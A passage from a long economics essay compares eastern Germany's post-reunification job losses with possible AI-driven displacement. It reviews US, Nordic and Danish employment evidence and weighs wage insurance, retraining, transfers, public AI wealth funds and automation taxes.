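Compared with other industries, the exposed ones ended up with 20 percent fewer young workers (0.87 / 1.09 = 0.80) and 5 percent fewer older ones (1.02 / 1.07 = 0.95). The young therefore lost about 16 percent relative to their older colleagues (0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84). The same calculation gives 15 percent for the years after the 2001 recession and 18 percent for those after the 2008 recession, so such a loss can happen without AI. But in both earlier cases, older workers in the exposed industries also lost about 7 percent of their jobs, while this time their employment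 did not fall. In a separate household survey, the gap is 12 percent, but it falls to 2 percent when every combination of occupation and state counts equally.

The widest claim comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), puts US white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below where it would be if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the gap comes from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs, and that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

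The 1.5 million depends heavily on the trend. The gap would disappear if the trend growth in white-collar jobs after 2019 were about two thirds of a percentage point a year lower. A Chicago Fed working paper, *"Missing" Workers and "Missing" Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2022), raised this objection to earlier counts, which assumed that favourable conditions before the pandemic would last. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) used the 2010 to 2019 trend and estimated 2.3 million missing jobs, though it may not cover the same occupations. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a trend.

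Most effects in the Nordic countries are smaller. In Norway's private sector, employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026. Employment weakened among young Norwegian software developers, but not clearly among young people in exposed occupations as a whole. Hernæs and Kostøl also summarise studies from Sweden and Finland. In the Swedish study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by 5.5 percent, partly because of interest rates. The Finnish studies found no effect.

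Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots earned no more or less than similar people who did not, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2 percent. Young Danes also lost ground in exposed occupations, but the firms that had adopted AI did not drive the decline. This is the best evidence against blaming AI because the Danish study, unlike the American payroll study, recorded who used AI. But its records stop in December 2024, before far more capable systems arrived.

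These countries had suffered no economy-wide job loss from AI when the records ended, but young Americans in exposed occupations had fallen behind, by a growing margin in the payroll data. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and is concentrated where AI replaces tasks, so AI probably explains part of it, but nobody has measured how much.

### Speed, breadth and warning

Eastern Germany lost 35 percent of its jobs in three years. American white-collar employment has fallen by about 2 percent in three and a half years, so its decline has been much slower so far.

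Forecasts differ from this record. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect firms to stop hiring junior staff first and then to remove one layer of employees after another, often when a recession gives them an occasion. The American figures fit the first step, but the later steps are still predictions. Drago and Laine add that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow firms down. East German firms had no such protection, because their customers could buy Western goods whatever the managers decided. AI could produce a shock as sudden as that of July 1990 if new firms built around it sold existing firms' services much more cheaply. A translation agency, for example, would then lose its clients even if it had kept all its staff.

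AI could eventually affect as many kinds of work as monetary union did, but it seems to affect different people first. In the East, formal schooling kept most of its value but experience did not, so older workers suffered most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the reverse with AI. Employment has fallen among young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. It has grown faster among experienced people in work that relies on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice.

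The East's later history more closely resembles disruption by AI. Firms there protected middle-aged staff and then had few openings for the large generation that left school in the late 1990s. American firms that keep experienced staff and stop recruiting could leave young people with similarly few openings, and layoff figures would not show this.

AI has given much more warning than reunification did. Less than eight months passed between the opening of the Wall and monetary union, and the planners' report on the East's finances was secret. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and researchers in Norway and at Stanford now publish monthly data on employment by exposure to AI. But a slowdown in hiring doesn't show which occupations will be affected next or how fast.

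### Output, and who would pay

The most important difference in favour of AI is that a machine that does the same work more cheaply normally raises output, whereas output in the East fell by about 30 percent. The formula for the cost of support, *b* = *n* × (*t* − *y*), shows why this matters. If one person in five loses all earnings, there are 0.25 recipients for every payer and *y* is zero. If each recipient gets 60 percent of what a payer used to earn, the cost is 0.25 × 0.60, or 15 percent of the payers' old income. That is more than three times what the formula gives for West Germans in 1991. But if AI raised the payers' incomes by 15 percent, they could pay all of it and be no worse off than before.

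Such a gain isn't certain. Danish workers reported that chatbots saved them time, but their pay did not change, and most used the time for other tasks. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but possible case in which output shrinks. If people expect AI to outdo them, they may stop learning difficult skills, and the next generation would have fewer skilled people to learn from. Carvalho's other concerns are political and apply even if output grows.

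The harder problem is finding people to pay. West Germany was a separate economy whose factories and tax revenue survived 1990 intact. AI will not leave a whole region untouched in the same way. The people best able to pay would be those who own the AI or whose work it makes more valuable, and they may live in the same street as those who lose. A government would have to tax them as a group without a border to separate them from everyone else. If most of the gain went to a few owners, an average rise of 15 percent would mean little to ordinary payers.

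### Where people could go and what they could learn

East Germans could move or commute to the West for work. AI reaches Hanover at the same time as Leipzig, so moving would help much less, and people would have to change occupation instead.

In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that roughly 11 million Americans, about 7 percent of workers, may have to change occupations over the next decade, within a range of 6 to 16 million. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, mainly in health care, construction and management. Only one in seven of those who have to change occupations could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential. These are projections by a firm that advises companies on such changes, but they suggest that displaced workers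 would have jobs to move to, though the move would be harder than it was for East Germans who went from Leipzig to Hanover.

In Denmark, chatbot users were slightly more likely than comparable workers to have entered a new occupation, often IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danes'. People who switch by choice are probably more able or ambitious than those who have to, so their earnings growth is weak evidence of how someone who loses a job to AI would fare.

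The comparison is weakest on skills. A bookkeeper in the East could learn West German tax law, which already existed and would still apply when the course ended. Even with the West German economy as a guide, officials trained most of the men on long retraining courses for construction, shortly before the building boom ended. AI keeps changing which skills are needed, so a two-year course may prepare people for tasks that software has taken over by the time they finish. Courses are also best at teaching codified knowledge, which AI seems to replace most easily. Carvalho points out that earlier machines took over physical tasks and let people move to work that needed more thought, and doubts that there will be more demanding work to move to this time.

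### Institutions under strain

In October 1990 eastern Germany received a complete set of laws, courts and insurance funds, with Westerners to help run them. A country disrupted by AI would have no such set to copy, because no country has tested rules for an economy in which AI does much of the work. But its existing institutions would stay in place. An accountant in Ohio who lost her job to AI would still deal with the same courts, banks and unemployment office, whereas East Germans had to learn new ones while they looked for work.

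Overload is the more likely danger, and job advertisements are an early case. Research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they have less intention of filling, presumably because the advertisements are now easy to write. Applicants then waste time on them, and vacancy counts become a less accurate measure of the demand for workers.

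AI could greatly increase the number of job applications, grant proposals and benefit appeals that offices receive, because the effort of writing them used to keep the numbers down. Eastern German courts were also short of qualified staff after reunification, but western states could lend them some. If every office is overloaded at once, none will have staff to lend.

### Germany with transfers, the United States without

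*Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London, 2026) uses history to examine whether generous transfers would protect a society from mass job loss. It compares Germany, which had such transfers, with the "China shock", which came without them. This surge of Chinese imports helped to shrink American manufacturing from the 1990s. Between 1990 and 2007, the share of working-age Americans with a factory job fell by a third.

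The US job market had recovered by 2006, when unemployment averaged 4.6 percent, even though 3 million factory jobs, 18 percent of the 2000 total, had gone and never returned, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). The people who had lost those jobs did much worse. In the areas most exposed to Chinese competition, growth in other jobs made up for about 60 percent of the factory losses between 2000 and 2010, according to research by the economist David Autor and colleagues that London cites. Nearly all of that recovery came from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs. Few people moved away, because the places they might have gone to were in similar trouble.

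The American figures below compare a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The political figures are an exception, because London gives only "more" and "less" exposed districts.

| | East Germany | US areas exposed to Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employment down 35% in three years | Employment rate 0.8 points lower |
| Income | Household incomes rose strongly | Wage income 2.1% lower |
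| Deaths | Brief rise among working-age men, then a long fall | 2 to 3 more deaths per 100,000 from suicide, drugs and alcohol |
| Families | Births down 40% in a year | Fewer marriages and births, more children in poor single-parent homes |
| Politics | Successor to the ruling party rose from 11% to 20% | Conservative Republicans 13 points more likely to win |

London concludes that transfers can prevent hardship and perhaps a rise in deaths, but cannot replace the status and purpose people get from work, and so do not prevent lasting political damage.

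The two cases differ in much more than transfers. The absence of a lasting wave of deaths in the East counts in favour of London's view, because job losses there were many times larger than the American differences. But Eastern hospitals and air also improved in those years, and the American deaths came largely from drug overdoses, at a time when opioids were spreading through the country. The German evidence on births and politics is weaker than it appears in the essay, because births would have dropped somewhat anyway and the Treuhand explains only a small part of the old ruling party's recovery. London's conclusion is still plausible, because life satisfaction and trust in others also suffered in the East while incomes rose.

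Autor himself has warned against comparing AI with the China shock. London reports that Autor told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that he expected AI to displace people more slowly, but London replies that AI is advancing faster than Autor assumed. The employment figures so far support Autor, since factory jobs fell by 18 percent in six years during the China shock, while white-collar jobs have fallen by 2 percent in the past three and a half years. Recovery from AI may be harder, however, because the American towns exposed to the China shock recovered mainly through first jobs for young people and newcomers, and AI's effects seem to be appearing in first jobs.

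### Votes and the "intelligence curse"

East Germans did not have to rely on Western goodwill, because joining under the Basic Law made them citizens of the state that would pay for reunification. They made up a fifth of its population and had enforceable claims to its pensions and unemployment benefits. Anyone dissatisfied with the terms could also move west. People who lose their work to AI in a rich democracy would also have votes and legal claims, but they could not threaten to move somewhere their labour was scarce.

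Drago and Laine doubt that votes would be enough. They argue that most governments rely on taxing what people earn, so they gain from citizens who are educated, healthy and reasonably content. Some states funded by oil neglect their people because their revenue does not depend on them. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would be in the same position and would have less reason to invest in ordinary people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. Carvalho similarly argues that elites would no longer have an incentive to support public education or a basic income. In his view, advanced countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions, and he expects armies to depend less on people too.

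Revenue is only one of the things that make a government care about its citizens. After reunification, more than half of public spending on eastern Germany went on pensions and other social support, much of it to people who would never work again, and these payments continued for decades. The state had no prospect of earning that money back through their taxes, but it paid because the law required it and because governments had to win elections. Norway has lived partly off oil since the 1970s without neglecting its schools and hospitals, probably because it was already a well-run democracy when it found the oil.

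Reunification shows that a country can support many people who produce little, but not that elections would keep their force in a country that needed hardly anyone's work. Most West German voters were workers or members of workers' families, and the state could not function without them, even if it had little need for the unemployed in the East. Drago and Laine themselves think elections need not lose their force, and want to spread control of AI and strengthen democratic institutions.

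Votes also help only where the government can tax the owners of AI. Carvalho thinks a few companies in the United States and China could dominate the industry worldwide. An office worker in Manila who lost a job to their software would have no vote in either country and no right to move there. That worker's position would be closer to that of Poles and Czechs in 1990, who had no rich partner but could keep their labour cheap through a weak currency. Keeping labour cheap may not work against AI. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett's argument that wages can fall only so far before people cannot live on them, while machines have no such minimum.

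## Which policies would carry over to a sudden loss of work to AI?

The safety net is the part of the German response most worth copying, since it covered people regardless of why they lost their jobs. Wage subsidies and training would also help, but only while employers would still hire people at some wage. Shares in AI companies could give people an income that grows as jobs disappear, though current proposals would pay little per person. Slowing the change would require rules that cover nearly every firm. Many of these ideas come from companies that sell AI and have an interest in how governments tax and regulate it.

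### Subsidising work

Most East German industrial firms failed because their labour costs were higher than what they could earn, which is a reason to subsidise jobs as well as support people without them. Germany never adopted the employment bonus that Akerlof and colleagues proposed, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

The current proposal closest to the bonus is wage insurance, in which the government temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The AI company Anthropic (2026) recommends it in a policy framework for the United States that adds stronger measures as unemployment rises. Wage insurance costs much less than the bonus, which would have gone to employers for every worker, because it leaves out people who never lost their jobs.

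The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale within Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces the programme's history up to 2022, when Congress let it lapse. From 2009, the insurance paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 a year would have received $5,000 a year.

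*Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) summarizes a study of the scheme that covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after the qualifying age. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, but the effect had disappeared after four. They earned about $18,000 more over those four years, mainly because they went back to work sooner. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue covered the scheme's cost.

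A national scheme might do worse. The economists warn that employers could offer lower pay if they knew many applicants would receive a top-up. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American result also comes from workers around 50. AI seems to be affecting people in their early twenties first, and graduates who never get a first job have no old wage to insure.

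Subsidies paid to employers have a weaker record. In *Do Hiring Subsidies Reduce Unemployment Among the Elderly?*, Boockmann, Zwick and colleagues (2007) used two changes in German law to study payments to firms that hired older unemployed people. They found a consistent effect only for women in eastern Germany. For other groups, firms mostly collected the money for people they would have hired anyway, which economists call deadweight. IZA World of Labor's *The effects of wage subsidies for older workers* points out that subsidised workers can also take jobs from others, for instance when a firm uses the subsidy to undercut its competitors.

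All of these schemes assume that the work is worth something to an employer. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that wages approach the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. Suppose that computing costs *c* a month and the state pays a share *s* of the wage. An employer will then pay at most:

highest wage = *c* / (1 − *s*)

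If the computing needed to do a worker's job costs $1,000, a 50 percent subsidy supports a wage of $2,000. If it costs $100, the same wage needs a 95 percent subsidy for work that is worth little to the firm. Restrepo's model allows for some work that only people do, and computing may stay expensive while it is scarce. Wage subsidies would therefore suit the early years of a shock better than its end.

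### Training when nobody knows which skills will last

In the East, short courses that built on people's existing occupations led to more regular jobs, while men whom officials sent to retrain for construction gained nothing on average. Anthropic and Equitable Growth both favour sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs that particular local employers need to fill. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six congressional bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026, which mainly aim to improve data and support training.

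TAA paid for training too, and Equitable Growth collects the evaluations.

| Evaluation | Whom it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 1981 | People on TAA and people on ordinary unemployment insurance | TAA did little to reduce their losses |
| Mathematica, on recipients in the late 1980s | TAA trainees and other unemployed people | No substantial gain in earnings within three years |
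| Reynolds and Palatucci, 2011 | TAA recipients with and without training | Trainees 10 to 12 points more likely to have a job |
| Mathematica, 2012 | TAA recipients and other unemployed people | Net loss to society of $53,802 per participant over four years |
| Hyman, 2018 | Workers assigned to lenient or strict officials | $50,000 more in earnings over ten years |

The last two results conflict, and Hyman's is probably more reliable. The 2012 study followed people for only four years, which included the Great Recession, and TAA recipients may have differed from other unemployed people in ways the data did not show. Hyman used the fact that some federal investigators approved far more applications than others did in the same industry, so who got help depended partly on which investigator handled the application.

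Hyman also found that the gains faded only in states where training was short, which seems to contradict the German results. But the longest courses in the East, which retrained people for a new occupation, greatly helped women, many of whom trained for office or health care jobs. Course length may matter less than whether employers still want the skill some years later.

The main difficulty with AI is that it may take over the new job before trainees recover the pay they lost during the course, leaving them worse off than if they had skipped it. Hyman's trainees gave up about $10,000 in pay while they studied and then gained about $5,000 a year on average, so they needed roughly two years in work to break even. Short courses are safer because trainees give up less pay, even if they learn less.

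Letting workers choose their own courses could also reduce the risk. A bookkeeper cannot predict demand any better than an employment office can, but thousands of people choosing for themselves are unlikely to crowd into one industry the way the East's retrained men did. Equitable Growth wants workers to have more choice, but warns against simply handing out large vouchers, because loosely regulated for-profit schools have a poor record. Some TAA recipients had to choose a course while still in shock at losing a job they had held for decades. Equitable Growth therefore recommends coaching, and it prefers wage insurance to training for older workers.

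### Paying people who have no work

Public money raised Eastern household incomes to more than 80 percent of the Western level by the late 1990s, while almost a fifth of the workforce was unemployed. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would extend unemployment insurance automatically. It would also make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out and to newcomers who could not find a first job. If unemployment rose above the worst level on record, it would move everyone towards the same basic payment, because basing payments on wages from a job lost years ago becomes harder to justify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could finance a universal basic income.

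The formula used for Germany and Korea, *b* = *n* × (*t* − *y*), also gives the cost of supporting people who lose their work to AI. Suppose 10 percent of workers lose all their earnings (*y* = 0) and each receives 60 percent of the average wage (*t* = 0.6). There are then 10 recipients for every 90 people still working, so *n* is 0.11 and *b* is 0.11 × 0.6, or about 7 percent of the remaining workers' earnings. If 30 percent lose their work, *n* is 0.43 and *b* rises to 26 percent. The number of recipients triples, but the cost to each remaining worker almost quadruples because fewer workers share it.

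The result changes if company owners also pay. Suppose workers originally receive 60 percent of national income and owners 40 percent, and total output stays the same when AI displaces some workers. Owners then collect what those workers used to earn.

| Who pays | 10% of workers displaced | 30% of workers displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining workers only | 7% of their earnings | 26% of their earnings |
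| Owners only | 8% of their income | 19% of their income |
| Everyone | 4% of all income | 11% of all income |

Even in the worse case, the owners would keep 40 percent of what they had gained.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which some workers become more productive with AI and others lose out. The tax that the first group must pay to protect the others' wages rises with the number of losers per winner. The right tax rate also changes as AI improves, so a government would have to keep adjusting it.

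Current tax systems are badly suited to a sudden loss of work to AI. Anthropic points out that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so revenue would shrink relative to the economy just as the cost of support rose. One answer is to tax AI itself. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a bill sponsored by Representative Greg Casar that would tax AI companies on their revenue or their tokens, the small units of text that models process, and use the money to pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment.

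Generous support could also discourage people from working, as Snower and Merkl argued about eastern Germany. Anthropic cites American research showing that longer benefits did little to discourage work during the Great Recession and the pandemic. But those slumps ended within a few years, while eastern Germany's lasted about fifteen, so the research is weak evidence about permanent support. Weaker incentives to look for work would matter less if AI left few jobs.

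Money does not answer London's objection that transfers cannot replace the status people get from work. Casar's jobs, or the state-supported care and repair work that Anthropic proposes, might replace some of that status. Germany's job-creation schemes generally delayed people's return to regular work, but the delay matters little where there is no regular work to return to.

### Sharing ownership before the gains arrive

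East Germans who had hoped for shares in the state's firms never received any. Several Americans now propose giving the public a stake in AI companies while those companies are still growing.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, among other ideas described in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The company calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their shares to an American public fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *美国版“AI全民红利”？* (鲍) reports that President Trump said in June he was open to public stakes in AI companies, and that a senior South Korean official proposed a "citizen dividend" from AI profits.

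Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a fund, which his office estimates would be worth about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A seven-member commission would use the shares' voting rights to block harmful decisions. Paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would distribute $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American. If the fund held only 5 percent of the companies' stock, the same payout rate would give each American about $100.

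Neither sum would replace a wage. If 30 percent of America's roughly 160 million workers lost their work and the larger fund paid only them, each would get about $7,300 a year, about half of what a full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays.

Shares in AI companies have one advantage over shares in East German factories. The factories lost their value in the same months that their workers lost their jobs. If AI companies grew rich by replacing workers, their shares would be worth most when people needed the money. A government that waited until then would have to buy the shares at a high price or take them from their owners. Anthropic makes a similar case for acting early, because the personal investment accounts it proposes need years to grow. It wants the new federal accounts for American children to cover more people and include AI shares. The accounts can now hold only index funds,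 according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

However, if AI companies compete fiercely, their customers could get most of the gains through low prices, and the shares would pay little. The fund would own half the stock, so people who relied on its payouts would also lose if the stock fell in value. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any such fall.

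Public ownership could also weaken regulation. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the state would have a reason never to let these companies fail. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies may want that, as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warns that combining state and AI companies could lead to mass surveillance.

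These objections are strongest against a large stake with voting rights. A small stake without votes would tempt the government less but also pay people less. Taxing AI profits would raise money without making the state a shareholder, although any government that depends on the revenue has some reason to protect those profits.

### Slowing the change

Some economists now want to slow AI's effects on work, much as Czechoslovakia's cheap currency softened its opening to Western competition. Anthropic says that if unemployment reached about 10 percent, it would support rules and incentives that control how fast firms replace workers. They would have to apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

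*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why firms might move too fast when left to themselves. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and most of that loss falls on other firms. The share of tasks that each firm automates is:

share = (*s* − *τ* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

Here *s* is the saving from automating a task, *ℓ* is the demand that all firms together lose as a result, *N* is the number of firms, *k* measures how quickly further automation becomes more costly, and *τ* is the tax per automated task. Suppose the saving is $50, the loss is $40, there are ten firms and *k* is 100. Without the tax, each firm bears only $4 of the loss and automates 46 percent of its tasks. A tax of $36 makes each firm pay for the rest of the loss, and the share of tasks it automates drops to 10 percent. The revenue could fund wage insurance or retraining.

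The tax works only if officials can see how much each firm has automated. The paper suggests that records of AI purchases may make this easier, and cites earlier work in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire. The tax would then be a temporary way to slow the change, much like the separate currency and wages that many Korean planners want for the North.

Phasing in Korean unification would fail if Northerners could move south freely, and a tax on automation would similarly fail if customers could buy from untaxed firms abroad, as East Germans bought Western goods. A law that covered only American firms would protect nurses and teachers, whose work is hard to import, far better than translators. Slowing AI would be easier than phasing in Korean unification in one respect, because a tax on firms does not deny any citizen the right to move.

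Slowing AI would also delay the extra output that could pay for support. Amodei would accept some inefficiency because he expects AI's productivity gains to make up for it, but slowing AI more would leave less of those gains. The extra time helps only if people use it to find other work, and many East Germans on short-time work did not. Anthropic's proposed tax credits for keeping staff could have the same result, so Anthropic would limit them to firms that moved people into substantially different jobs.

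A rule based only on 10 percent unemployment could also take effect too late. In early 1991, the East's rate was still below that level because so many people were on short-time work. Anthropic does want governments to watch other signs too, such as how many people have stopped looking for work.

### Reaching people quickly

East Germans who lost their jobs qualified for unemployment benefit without having to prove that monetary union was to blame. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program (TAA) shows what can go wrong when workers must prove the cause. They had to show that imports had caused their layoff, and in the first six years officials approved none of the 26 applications. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then tightened them again, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15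 percent.

Equitable Growth compares the reach of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) with the up to 2 million US jobs lost to the surge in Chinese imports. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. At that rate of coverage, reaching 2 million people would have taken about fifteen years. Workers who qualified often waited months or years for help.

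Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder still. A manufacturer can point to the imports that replaced its product, but a firm that stops hiring juniors may be responding to AI, interest rates or both. GovAI questions whether anyone can make the measurements that the bills in Congress rely on. Equitable Growth therefore wants most help to go to everyone who loses a job, with extra support for those whom AI harms most. Officials could list high-risk occupations in advance, so that people in them qualify automatically. The drawback is the cost, because the state would also pay many people who would have found work quickly on their own.

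Refusing help to people who lose their jobs may also have political consequences. Equitable Growth cites the political scientist Yotam Margalit, who found that in 2004 voters punished the governing party more for job losses to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had refused more applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Other researchers found that counties with more TAA approvals gave Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016. These are correlations, but they fit the pattern in East Germany, where people who lost their jobs also lost interest in politics and turned away from the established parties.

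### Offices that are ready, and local people in charge

A country facing AI disruption would have to rely on its own benefit offices, with no equivalent of the western German states to lend it officials. Anthropic considers American unemployment insurance unprepared because many states run it on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. States took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Equitable Growth also urges Congress to strengthen the system before any large disruption. Neglect did lasting damage to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), because in the 1980s states had to apply for administrative money every year and so could not hire permanent staff to advise workers.

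Better benefit offices would help in any recession, even if AI never caused mass unemployment, which makes them the safest investment discussed here. But politicians get little credit for replacing old software, and a modern system can still pay only what the law allows.

Eastern resentment of the Treuhand is a reason to give local people a say as well. Equitable Growth describes the automation funds that some American unions and employers set up in the 1960s, when machines were replacing factory workers. Labour, management and outside experts made the decisions together. At the meatpacker Armour & Company, the fund's leaders did badly at first, then learned to combine training with relocation help and government programmes. The funds only softened the losses.

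Such funds relied on unions, which now represent few workers in American private firms. A software developer in Denver may also have little in common with others in the city who lose work to AI. Local control can favour those who already have jobs, as social plans did in the East. A fund for AI would need to give seats to people who have not yet been hired, since they seem to be the first to lose out.
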